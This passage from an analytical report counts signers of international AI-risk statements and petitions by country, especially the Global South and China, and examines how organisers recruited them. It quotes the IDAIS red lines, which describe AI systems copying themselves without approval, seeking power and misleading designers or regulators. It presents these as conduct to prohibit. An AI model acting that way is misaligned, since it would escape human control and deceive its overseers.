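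Counting these people by origin isn't feasible, though it would certainly find more from the Global South. Viveros Alvarez, for example, is Mexican. On the open list, Paola Galvez Callirgos is a Peruvian lawyer who counts as Western because she works for Globethics, an ethics foundation in Geneva. Most of the others have no published record of nationality.

### The Chinese signers

China accounts for 13 people across the three lists, or 1.7%, compared with 1.3% on the extinction-risk statement. Its share is highest among the featured people, at 6.2%, and falls to 2.2% among the other initial signers and 0.9% on the open list.

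The nine early signers all work for organisations in Beijing, five of them at Tsinghua University. They are senior figures. Andrew Yao has won the Turing Award, Ya-Qin Zhang was president of the search company Baidu, and Xue Lan is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Jie Tang founded Z.ai, which develops the GLM models and also signed as an organisation. No head of a Chinese AI developer signed the 2023 statement. By contrast, the heads of the Western developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed in 2023 but are not on the Global Call's lists, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is.

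The four Chinese signers on the open list are much less prominent: a teacher at Guizhou Normal University, a professor at Guangzhou University, the founder of a Beijing law firm and the general manager of a company in Tianjin. Almost no one in China seems to have signed without an invitation, though the organisers may not have published every name.

By affiliation, the home page lists as many people from China as from the entire Global South, with four each. By origin, it lists seven from the Global South and four from China. All three lists together include 51 people from the Global South and 13 from China.

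### What opening the list did

Opening the call to further signers raised the Global South's share, which is 5.1% among the 292 featured and initial signers and at least 8.0% on the open list. The increase is fairly certain, because even if everyone of uncertain origin on the first two lists came from the Global South, the share there would be 7.2%, below the open list's minimum.

But most of the rise came early. The open list is probably in rough order of signing, since it isn't alphabetical, colleagues often appear next to each other, and one person's two entries are consecutive. The first 200 entries are very different from the rest.

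| Part of the list | People | Clearly Global South | Share | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Featured and other initial signers | 292 | 15 | 5.1% | 3 |
| Open list, first 200 entries | 200 | 27 | 13.5% | 13 |
| Open list, remaining entries | 252 | 9 | 3.6% | 45 |
| All three lists | 744 | 51 | 6.9% | 61 |

If the order is roughly chronological, the Global South's share of all the names rose from 5.1% to 8.5% over the first 200 additions, then fell to 6.9%. Unplaced signers could explain part of the drop, since there are many more of them among the later additions. But 25 of those 45 unplaced signers would have to be from the Global South to bring the later additions' share up to 13.5%. A few probably are, but 25 seems too many, since several others describe their jobs in French or appear among the Turkish signatures.

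The early part of the open list includes the leaders of many civil-society groups, such as Media Rights Agenda in Nigeria, ChildSafeNet in Nepal and ICT Watch in Indonesia, as well as professors in São Paulo, Guadalajara and Rabat. More Europeans and students appear later in the list, which includes nearly 30 students in total, not counting doctoral candidates.

Four countries outside the English-speaking world stand out on the open list.

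**France** has about 60 signers, far more than the whole Global South, but only 11 of them are among the first 200 entries. The French signers include researchers at the national research centre CNRS, five state school system employees, a fire-service corporal and an employee of the electricity grid operator. The strong French response isn't surprising, since CeSIA is based in Paris and the campaign has a French-language page, the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*.

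**Italy** has about 30 signers. Most are at universities or public research bodies, in cities including Bologna, Parma, Naples and Genoa. Their names are spread through the list.

**Germany** also has about 30 signers. Seven of them, at institutions in Munich, Berlin and Heidelberg, appear within eight consecutive entries near the end of the list, so they probably heard about the call from the same source. CeSIA's newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* reported that 145 professors in Germany had signed a separate declaration that echoed the Global Call. It is unclear whether the seven were among them.

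**Türkiye** has 15 signers, 11 of them within a stretch of 30 entries. They include people at Galatasaray University, Istanbul Bilgi University and the national research council, along with a corporate trainer and the founder of a psychology practice. AI Safety Türkiye, a local group, publicised the call in a blog post, *Global Call for Red Lines*, and signed the call as an organisation, which may explain some of the cluster. Counting Türkiye as part of the Global South raises the Global South's share of the open list from 8.0% to 11.3%.

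About 80 people on the open list, or a bit more than one in six, are from the United States, compared with about two in five of the initial signers. Opening the list made the campaign less American. Europeans made up most of the difference, and people in Africa, Asia and Latin America only a small part of it.

### The organisations

Sixteen of the 100 organisations have their headquarters in the Global South, twice the proportion on the open list of individuals:

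- **South Asia (6):** Digital Futures Lab, Future Shift Labs and the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law in India; the Center for Media Research and ChildSafeNet in Nepal; and the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication.
- **Africa (5):** Paradigm Initiative, the Centre for Information Technology and Development, Tech Hive Advisory and the Africa Tech for Development Initiative in Nigeria; and Gambia Participates.
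- **Latin America (3):** C Minds in Mexico, the journalism foundation Fundación Gabo in Colombia and the internet-policy group LAPIN in Brazil.
- **South-East Asia (2):** the Manushya Foundation in Thailand and AI Safety Vietnam.

Another nine organisations, such as Crafting Tomorrow and the ALGOR Association, can't be located from their names. They could raise the figure to 25% at most. Four organisations are in China: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Research Institute. The Artificial Intelligence International Institute may be a fifth.

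About 20 of the 68 Western organisations work mainly on AI safety or extreme risks, including the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and PauseAI, compared with only one of the 16 from the Global South, AI Safety Vietnam. Ten of the others deal with digital rights, the media, child protection or the use of technology in development, and five work on technology policy and law. Most of these groups have only recently added AI to their older work on issues such as surveillance, internet access and press freedom. They may have signed because the call mentions disinformation and human rights violations, but the campaign doesn't link to any published explanation of their reasons.

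The organisations' Global South share has fallen over time, much as it did among individuals. The first 63 organisations on the home page are in nearly alphabetical order and the rest are in no order, which suggests that the organisers compiled the first block for the launch and added the others as they came in. Thirteen of the first 63 are from the Global South (21%), but only three of the next 37 (8%). At least five of the six unplaced organisations in the later group would have to be from the Global South for its share to match the first group's.

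The organisations and individuals overlap, so adding them together would be wrong. Six of the 16 organisations are also listed as the employers of seven of the 51 individuals. Paradigm Initiative, for instance, signed as an organisation, and two of its staff signed as individuals.

### What the Global South signers do

The next table sorts 54 signers from the Global South by region and role. It includes the 51 counted by affiliation, plus Santos, Ressa and Sagasti, who are included because of their origin.

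| Role | Latin America | Africa | South Asia | South-East Asia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former leaders and ministers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Officials and judges | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Digital-rights, media and other civil-society groups | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| AI policy and research bodies outside universities | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Academics and students | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Business and other | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
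| Total | 20 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 54 |

Academics make up a much smaller share of the Global South signers than they did in 2023. They were 20 of the 26 Global South signers of the 2023 extinction-risk statement. On the red lines call, they are 14 of the 51 people in the affiliation count, or 27%, and two of the 14 are students. Civil-society groups had no Global South signers on the 2023 statement but have as many as academia on the red lines call.

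Half of the Latin American signers are at universities or research centres, including the University of São Paulo, Tecnológico de Monterrey, Andrés Bello University in Chile and Di Tella University in Argentina. Only one of the 17 African signers is an academic, an economist at Mohammed V University in Morocco, whereas five academics at African institutions signed the 2023 statement. The other African signers work for digital-rights and other advocacy groups, governments and small AI institutes.

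Most of the officials who signed are mid-ranking. Eugenio Garcia, the tech ambassador at Brazil's foreign ministry, is the best placed to influence international talks, and he also signed the 2023 statement. The others include Salau in Nigeria, an adviser at Brazil's lower house, a Brazilian public defender posted to East Timor and the deputy chair of South Africa's statistics council. Eight members of the European Parliament have signed, but no sitting legislator from the Global South has, and neither has a serving minister.

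The table includes almost no one from AI safety groups. The only possible exceptions are the two leaders of AI Safety Asia, who are not assigned to a category in the count. The seven people at AI policy and research bodies, such as Digital Futures Lab in India and the Afriq'AI Institute, work on broader questions.

### Which countries are missing

The 54 people come from 23 countries, but four of those countries supply nearly half of them.

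| Country | People | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 8 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 7 | 4 |
| India | 6 | 3 |
| Mexico | 5 | 1 |
| Philippines | 3 | 0 |
| Nepal | 2 | 2 |
| Argentina, Chile, Indonesia, Morocco, Pakistan, South Africa | 2 each | 0 |
| Colombia, Gambia, Thailand, Vietnam | 1 each | 1 each |
| Ecuador, Kenya, Peru, Rwanda, Senegal, Tanzania, Uganda | 1 each | 0 |
| Bangladesh | 0 | 1 |

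Uganda's inclusion is only probable, because the entry for the Ubuntu Center for AI's director doesn't include a country. Nigeria's total includes a Paradigm Initiative employee who may work in another African country.

Nigeria is the biggest change from 2023, when nobody at a Nigerian institution signed. Indonesia and Argentina were also missing then and now have two signers each. Egypt, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Iran are still missing, though each has roughly 90 million people or more. Bangladesh's radio network signed, but no individual from Bangladesh did.

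India accounts for six of the 744 people (0.8%), and two of the six are students. That is low for a country with so many software engineers and AI researchers that also hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, three months before the date of the list. Indonesia and Pakistan have only two signers each, and Pakistan's two are at the same small firm.

Central Asia, Central America, the Caribbean, the Pacific islands and the Arab countries between Egypt and Iraq have no clear signer. French-speaking West and Central Africa has one, the Senegalese judge, although a Paris organisation leads the campaign and France has about 60 people on the open list. Russia, which is not counted as part of the Global South here, also has none, though it had three on the 2023 statement. Some of the 61 unplaced people may come from one or two of these places.

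## Do other international AI risk calls look different?

Some other calls look very different, but the Global Call has the highest known share of signers from the Global South, at 6.9%, compared with 3.8% for the extinction-risk statement. The main series of statements by invited scientists has 58 signers, of whom 25 work in China and none in the Global South. The largest petitions have tens of thousands of names but no figures by country. An open letter from employees of AI companies lists each signer's employer but not their country.

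### Small groups of invited scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of a few dozen scientists and policy experts, who draft and sign a joint statement each time. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the series.

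The second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, is the closest precedent for the Global Call. Its participants proposed red lines 18 months before the Global Call launched. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that no AI system should do any of the following:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions to unduly increase its own power
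- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signers' affiliations for the first four dialogues. The table counts these affiliations by the same rules as before.

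| Dialogue | Signers | The West | China | Singapore | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 10 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 18 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Different people, all four** | **58** | **31** | **25** | **2** | **0** |

Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs Singapore's AI Safety Institute, was the only signer of the Beijing statement who worked outside the West and China. Of the ten Western signers, five worked at American institutions, two in Canada and two in Britain, and the tenth was Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. The five at American institutions include Gillian Hadfield because the list now gives her post at Johns Hopkins, but the organisers' account of the meeting has her at the University of Toronto.

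These figures are more reliable than those for the longer lists. Four of the 58 people have no institution beside their names, but their countries are easy to identify. Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the other three have worked mainly in Canada or the United States. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit whose head signed all four statements, keeps its own list under the title *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. That list includes one more signer for Oxford, one more for Beijing and two more for Venice, all of whom are already among the 58.

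It would be easy to read too much into the zero. If 58 people had the same chance of coming from the Global South as the signers of the extinction-risk statement, about two of them would, and the chance of having none would be

$$(1 - 0.038)^{58} \approx 0.11$$

or about one in nine. The organisers chose whom to invite, so this is only a yardstick, but it suggests that IDAIS isn't much further from the Global South than the 2023 statement was. The big difference is in the Chinese share, which is 43% for IDAIS and 1.3% for the extinction-risk statement. Without the Safe AI Forum's four staff members, the split is almost even, with 27 people from the West and 25 from China.

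The Chinese signers are also more varied than in 2023. In Beijing they included the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), the head of research at ByteDance and the chairman of the software company AsiaInfo. At least six of the nine early Chinese signers of the Global Call had already signed an IDAIS statement, so the dialogues may have helped the campaign recruit signers in China.

The near-even split reflects the dialogues' purpose. Bengio described the Beijing meeting as a chance to "bring together experts from China and the West", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, and said that the leading countries in AI needed to collaborate. Choosing participants this way is reasonable if the aim is to get the two countries with the most advanced AI to restrain themselves. It also means that the criticism that these calls are a Western and Chinese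 project fits the dialogues better than it fits either of the main statements.

Some of the proposals would apply to every country, including those with no signers. The Beijing signers wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether an international audit found that its AI regulations met global standards. Indonesia and Ghana would have to meet those standards or lose market access, though nobody from either country signed the proposal. The signers asked for institutions that would govern AI inclusively and share its benefits broadly, but didn't say who should set the standards.

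The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, kept the same focus. According to the text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants wrote that "leading AI jurisdictions", naming the United States and China, have a particular responsibility for coordinating against AI-enabled attacks. They mentioned poorer countries mainly as places to protect, asking governments to pay particular attention to regions where weak biosecurity creates "shared vulnerabilities". Tsinghua's English report, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), names only the four founders among the signers, which is too few for a count.

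**The host city seems to affect who signs.** Chinese signers made up half the total at the two dialogues in China (28 of 56) but 30% at the two in Europe (15 of 50). People may find it easier to attend a meeting in their own country, and local co-hosts bring their own contacts. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners for the 2025 meeting, and five of its 32 signers, including Yao, worked at one of the two.

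The same thing may have happened in Singapore. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is a joint document by invited experts, not an open call. Among 22 consecutive names on its list, from Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind to Sara Hooker of Adaption Labs, five people work in Singapore, one in South Korea, one in China, and 15 at Western organisations or the UN's development agency in New York. Three of the 22 had also signed IDAIS statements. This isn't a full count, but it shows an Asian host adding people from its own city to a group otherwise much like the ones that meet in Europe.

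No IDAIS meeting has taken place in the Global South. If the pattern holds, a dialogue in Nairobi or New Delhi co-hosted by a local university would probably bring the first signers from the Global South.

### Petitions with famous names and a large crowd

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. It ran the two largest petitions on the subject, and famous people make up a tiny share of the signers in both.

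The first was the pause letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The early signers who made the news, such as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, were therefore among roughly the first 4%, and readers can infer almost nothing from them about where the rest came from. The institute's website gives a total for each of its open letters but no figures by country.

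FLI could find out at little cost. It would only have to draw a few hundred names at random from the list and place each one. In this case the pollsters' formula would be valid, because the list itself is the population and every name would have the same chance of selection. If 5% of 400 randomly chosen signers worked in the Global South, the margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.021$$

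or about 2 points either way. Signers who are hard to place would widen the range, perhaps by a lot, since about one in eight people on the Global Call's open list can't be placed at all. But even a range of 3% to 20% would be more than anyone knows now.

The second petition is the Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI launched on 22 October 2025. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They would lift it only once there is broad scientific consensus that such systems can be built safely and strong public support for building them. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) reported over 700 prominent signers at launch, while The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported over 800.

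The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced more than 15,000 signatures for its *Statement on Superintelligence* on the first day. One copy of the statement shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Another FLI page gives 134,015. That page is probably more recent, since it also mentions a declaration from March 2026, but FLI doesn't explain the difference.

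The 800 or so prominent signers are about 1% of everyone who signed, whichever total is used. Even a complete count of them by country would leave the countries of the other 99% unknown. The two groups could easily differ, because FLI sought out many of the prominent signers, while anyone online could sign.

The launch release gives some idea of whom FLI wanted people to notice. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which FLI's website dates to the March after the launch, names 25 signers. Sixteen have had mainly American careers, eight are from Canada, Britain or elsewhere in Europe, and one, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, is Israeli. None is from the Global South, compared with two of the 18 people named in the Global Call's release.

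None of the 25 is from China either, although Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the signers, as The Asia Business Daily reported. The Center for AI Safety highlighted its Chinese signatures in 2023, whereas FLI's release describes its coalition as politically diverse, with examples mostly from American politics. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

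FLI's evidence of public support also came from the US. With the statement, it published a national poll in which 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Hardin then wrote that the statement and the poll reflect "a growing global consensus". A survey of Americans and a list of mostly Western celebrities are weak evidence of a global consensus, though one may exist. The numbers of signers living in countries such as India or Nigeria, if FLI has them, would have been much better evidence.

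The Elders, the group of former leaders that Juan Manuel Santos now chairs, co-sponsored a third FLI letter in February 2024. The group has more reach outside the West, but the letter's 2,672 signatures again come with no country totals. The letter asked world leaders to act on climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so we wouldn't learn much about who worries about AI from where its signers live.

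### A letter from inside the AI companies

In "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that it had more than 1,200 signers on the first full day, including some senior executives. Le360 reported 1,273 in *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), published on 30 July, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 in a post a few days later.

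That is nearly twice as many people as signed the extinction-risk statement, but an affiliation count is close to useless here. The companies most prominent in the coverage, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all have their headquarters in the United States or Britain. The headquarters rule would therefore place nearly everyone in the West, including any engineer at Microsoft's Hyderabad offices.

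For a list made up entirely of company staff, the rule shows only that the leading AI developers aren't based in the Global South. Counting signers by origin would certainly give a different result, because these companies hire from all over the world, but it would require checking more than a thousand biographies.

The letter is international mainly in what its signers ask for, which is mechanisms that could work across borders. They addressed it only to the US government. In a supporting statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI's leaders also wanted the US government to take the lead, with help from OpenAI, its competitors and open-source developers. Whether anyone from Kenya signed the letter therefore matters less than it would for a proposed UN agreement.

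### Calls for young people, faith leaders and developing countries

Other calls draw on different groups of people, and at least one organiser records signers' countries. Encode, an organisation of young campaigners on AI policy, ran a call named AI 2030. It often prints the country beside a signer's entry, such as "Rio de Janeiro / Brazil" for the group ImpactRIO or "Gothenburg / Sweden" for a local AI safety group, so readers can count those entries by country without looking up employers. The call has at least two Latin American signers, ImpactRIO on one list and the deputy director of a Colombian disarmament campaign on another list of 150 "Today's Leaders". Many of the other signers are Americans and Europeans at places such as Stanford, Yale and Sciences Po.

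Nobel laureates held an assembly on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's traditional summer retreat. The more than 200 participants included laureates, AI company staff, nuclear weapons experts and leaders of several faiths, according to Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The article doesn't break them down by country. Churches and other faith groups have large memberships in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, so they might reach people whom AI researchers don't, but the presence of leaders from several faiths isn't evidence that this assembly did.

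Zhang (2024), in *Closing Remarks of AI for Developing Countries Forum 2024*, said that about 150 non-governmental organisations had endorsed the 2024 AI for Developing Countries Initiative by 15 July of that year. He did not say which countries they came from. The forum took place in Vienna and its main partner was the Swiss Chinese Law Association, so the initiative did not necessarily start in developing countries.

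The initiative also has a different subject. Its backers mainly want fair access to AI and a share of the benefits, and are less concerned with catastrophic risk. Even if all 150 organisations were African or Asian, their support would show that groups there will sign something about AI, but not that they would sign a warning about extinction. The Global Call is a slightly better clue, since most of the Global South organisations that signed it work on rights, media or development.

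### Does the way organisers gather names explain the difference?

The table puts the calls side by side, with the two main statements for comparison. All the shares are affiliation counts.

| Call | How organisers gathered names | Signers | Global South | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, first four dialogues | Small invited group | 58 | 0 | 25 (43%) |
| Global Call, featured and other initial signers | Curated list | 292 | 15 (5.1%) | 9 (3.1%) |
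| Superintelligence, prominent signers | Curated list | Over 700 | No country data | At least 2 |
| Extinction-risk statement | Open form, with identity checks | 689 | 26 (3.8%) | 9 (1.3%) |
| Global Call, open list | Open form, with review | 452 | 36 (8.0%) | 4 (0.9%) |
| Global Call, organisations | Organisations, with review | 100 | 16 (16%) | 4 (4%) |
| Pause letter | Open sign-up | 31,810 | No country data | No country data |
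| Superintelligence, all signatures | Open sign-up | 71,390 or 134,015 | No country data | No country data |
| Pacing the Frontier | Employees of AI companies | 1,324 | No country data | No country data |

Among the lists that can be counted, organisations have the highest share from the Global South, followed by the Global Call's open list, the curated lists and the invited groups. The order is almost reversed for the share from China. Organisers who choose people one by one seem to look for senior Chinese scientists, and few people in China sign on their own initiative.

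The ranking is less solid than it looks, because three of the five usable rows come from a single campaign. Those three can be compared fairly because they share a text and organisers, but comparing across campaigns is harder. The extinction-risk statement also had an open form, but it has a lower share than the Global Call's curated list. People anywhere can sign an open form if they hear about it, and in 2023 the news seems to have spread mostly through Western universities and AI companies.

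The biggest gap is in the data on mass petitions. The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence together have at least 100,000 signatures, about 70 times as many as the extinction-risk statement and all the Global Call's lists of individuals combined. The usual picture of who signs these calls would be about right if 2% of those signatures came from the Global South, but wrong if 10% did, which would be at least 10,000 people.

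None of the calls in the table began in the Global South. The table also doesn't include appeals by parliamentarians or churches, or any made around the AI summit in India in February 2026 or the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that July. The signers of such calls could come from quite different places, so the ranking above shouldn't be applied to them.

Small invited groups have the lowest share of signers from the Global South, but their share is also the easiest to change. Four more Global South signers at the Venice dialogue would have raised its share to 11%, higher than on any of the lists of individuals in the table. Raising the share for the Statement on Superintelligence by one percentage point would take several hundred more Global South signatures if the lower signature total is used, and more than a thousand if the higher one is used.

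## How were signers recruited, and who reached the Global South?

Both campaigns' organisers started with people they already knew and relied on them to share the text. The 2023 extinction-risk statement's organisers have described no outreach to the Global South. The Global Call's organisers took steps that could have reached people there, such as contacting civil-society groups and translating the text into Portuguese, Spanish and Swahili, but Maria Ressa is the only person from the Global South whose recruitment they describe.

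### How the 2023 statement spread

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* credits CAIS with writing it. Both accounts can be true, but neither shows whose idea it was to use a single sentence.

In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that the statement was kept to 22 words to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS told him that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message.

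The names came in roughly this order:

1. The organisers showed the text to a few high-profile AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google.
2. The text then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed.
3. CAIS published the statement with a web form that anyone could fill in.
4. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact.

The first step depended on personal connections, and Krueger was well connected. His memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, describes his studies in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors. He once argued with Bengio and others about AI risk in an email thread of 66 replies, 21 of them his own. Bengio is now second on the list, after Hinton. A researcher in Kampala with the same worries would have needed a link to this circle to see the text before it was public.

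The second step favoured a few companies in California and London. Hendrycks described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concerns only in private. Organisers can invite such people only if they have heard about the concerns, usually through a colleague or friend. By the day after the launch, 55 of the 376 signers worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with 17 at institutions in the Global South.

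The web form was more open, but people had to hear about it first. The checks were fairly light. After someone signed, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) told them it "may" verify their email address or contact them to confirm their identity. It is easier to check someone who has a university or company email address, or who knows somebody at CAIS, than a self-employed engineer in Lagos with a private email address and no staff page. There is no evidence that CAIS turned such people away, and this step probably mattered much less than the first two.

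The Future of Life Institute has a stricter procedure for its open letters. It checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review the names. It marks a signature as "verified" only after an extra step, such as contacting the signer directly or finding a public declaration that they signed. Well-known people and those already in touch with the institute can get this mark more easily.

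### Did anyone look for signers in China or the Global South in 2023?

The Center for AI Safety highlighted its Chinese signatures in its press release but hasn't explained how it got them. The four launch signers from China were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Tse may well have introduced the others, given his work on AI safety, but this is a guess.

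Word of mouth among AI researchers is a weaker explanation for the Global South signers. Several of the 17 academics on the launch list, such as a haematologist in Cape Town and an art professor in Pretoria, had no obvious connection to AI safety.

CAIS may have emailed large numbers of academics directly. It probably did look beyond computer science, since it highlighted philosophers, legal scholars, physicists and climate scientists among the signers in its press release. Or people like these may have read the news on launch day and filled in the form. Either way, there is no sign that anyone chose them because of their country.

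### Who gathered names for the Global Call

Recruitment for the Global Call for AI Red Lines is much better documented, because its organisers published a long page of acknowledgements. According to that page, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA researched possible campaigns, drafted the first versions of the text in February 2025 and coordinated the project until The Future Society joined in July. The journalist Jared Perlo had suggested the partnership.

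The work took far longer than CeSIA expected. Segerie wrote in a reply under the launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, that some of his colleagues thought they could finish within ten days of the French AI summit that February. His own estimate was longer but still ten times too short.

Of the three lead organisations, CeSIA started the project and helped identify the most important signers, while The Future Society managed the signatures and led much of the contact with policymakers and civil society. Stuart Russell and Mark Nitzberg of the third, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, endorsed the project early, and the campaign's home page lists Nitzberg as an organiser. The acknowledgements don't credit anyone at the Berkeley centre with collecting names, so the centre may have contributed mainly credibility.

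The acknowledgements name seven people for collecting or managing signatures, plus two fellows who helped in the final phase:

- Florent Berthet and Manuel Bimich identified key signers.
- Delfina Belli collected key Italian signers.
- Niki Iliadis and Anoush Tatevossian contacted policymakers and civil-society organisations.
- Felix Dorn helped with outreach to AI companies.
- Tereza Zoumpalova managed the signatures at The Future Society.

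The organisers also thank five signers for recruiting others. Three worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, one at FAR.AI and one on the International AI Safety Report. None was at an institution in the Global South. The recruiters' affiliations help to explain why 38 of the 227 less prominent initial signers worked at Google, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI.

The two campaigns also shared some expertise. Adam Khoja, whom the organisers describe as the lead for the CAIS statement, commented on the draft and advised on strategy. Other people and groups from the same field, including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and SaferAI, also gave feedback on the text. The organisers name no organisation based in the Global South among their advisers, but they say the full list is very long, so it may include some.

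Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum was another adviser, which makes it more likely that the International Dialogues on AI Safety helped the Global Call recruit in China. But the organisers thank Heide only for strategic advice and don't say that he contacted anyone.

### What a dedicated recruiter seems to achieve

Belli is the only person in the acknowledgements whose recruiting focused on one country, Italy. Six of the 65 people on the home page are Italian, including the former prime minister Enrico Letta and the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi, compared with seven who are originally from the entire Global South.

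She can't be credited with every Italian signer. A campaign looking for Nobel laureates would have approached Parisi anyway, and Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, was another obvious choice. Still, Italy has about 59 million people and no major AI company, and it is hard to see why it has six featured signers while India has none, unless someone was asking Italians in particular. The acknowledgements list nobody with a similar job for India, Nigeria or Brazil.

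A simple model shows why this kind of direct approach matters. Suppose signers recruit the next wave of signers, and each brings in the same number. Let $s_n$ be the Global South's share of wave $n$. Let $a$ be the share of Global South signers' recruits who are also from the Global South, and $b$ the corresponding share for everyone else's recruits. Then

$$s_{n+1} = a\,s_n + b\,(1 - s_n)$$

and over many waves the share settles at

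$$s^* = \frac{b}{1 - a + b}$$

This example uses invented figures, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.03$. If nobody in the first wave is from the Global South, the shares in the next three waves are 3.0%, 4.7% and 5.7%. If a fifth of the first wave is from the Global South, the shares are 14.4%, 11.2% and 9.4%. Both sequences eventually settle at about 7%. Doubling $b$ to 0.06 raises the final share to 13%.

Recruiting more people from the Global South at the start helps for a while, but the effect fades if Western signers keep sending the link mostly to other Westerners. Real campaigns have few waves, so the starting names matter more than the final share suggests. The Global Call's open list somewhat fits this pattern, since the Global South share is much higher in the first 200 entries than in the rest. But a burst of emails to civil-society groups around the launch would produce the same pattern,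 and we can't tell from the list which explanation is right.

### The rule, the review and the launch

Signers are supposed to be people or organisations "of significant standing or achievement", but no definition of that phrase has been published. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* home page has separate forms for individuals and organisations, with a notice that the confirmation email can take up to 48 hours.

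A rule like this can favour people whose achievements the reviewers recognise. A team in Paris will know what a chair at the Sorbonne means, but may have to look up what a district education officer in Bihar does. I doubt this had much effect, since the reviewers don't seem to have applied the rule strictly. The wording may have had a larger effect by discouraging people from applying. There is no way to check, because the organisers don't publish how many applications they rejected, and nobody records who read the rule and decided not to apply.

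At the launch, Ressa became the campaign's most visible voice from the Global South. Arthur Grimonpont, who also drafted the first version of the FAQ, pitched the idea to her. The acknowledgements mention his pitch in connection with the announcement, so it isn't certain that he also obtained her signature. Three days after the launch, the organisers presented the call at an AI Safety Connect event at UN headquarters, as planned in the Global Call for AI Red Lines launch release.

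A UN launch puts a text in front of diplomats from every region, but it can't explain the signatures that the organisers had already collected. The share of signers from the Global South is higher in the early part of the open list, which is where any effect of the launch would appear.

### Translations

The Global Call for AI Red Lines credits translators for German, Japanese, Italian, Portuguese, Swahili and Spanish, but none for Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian or Chinese. On its French page, the signers' statements remain in English.

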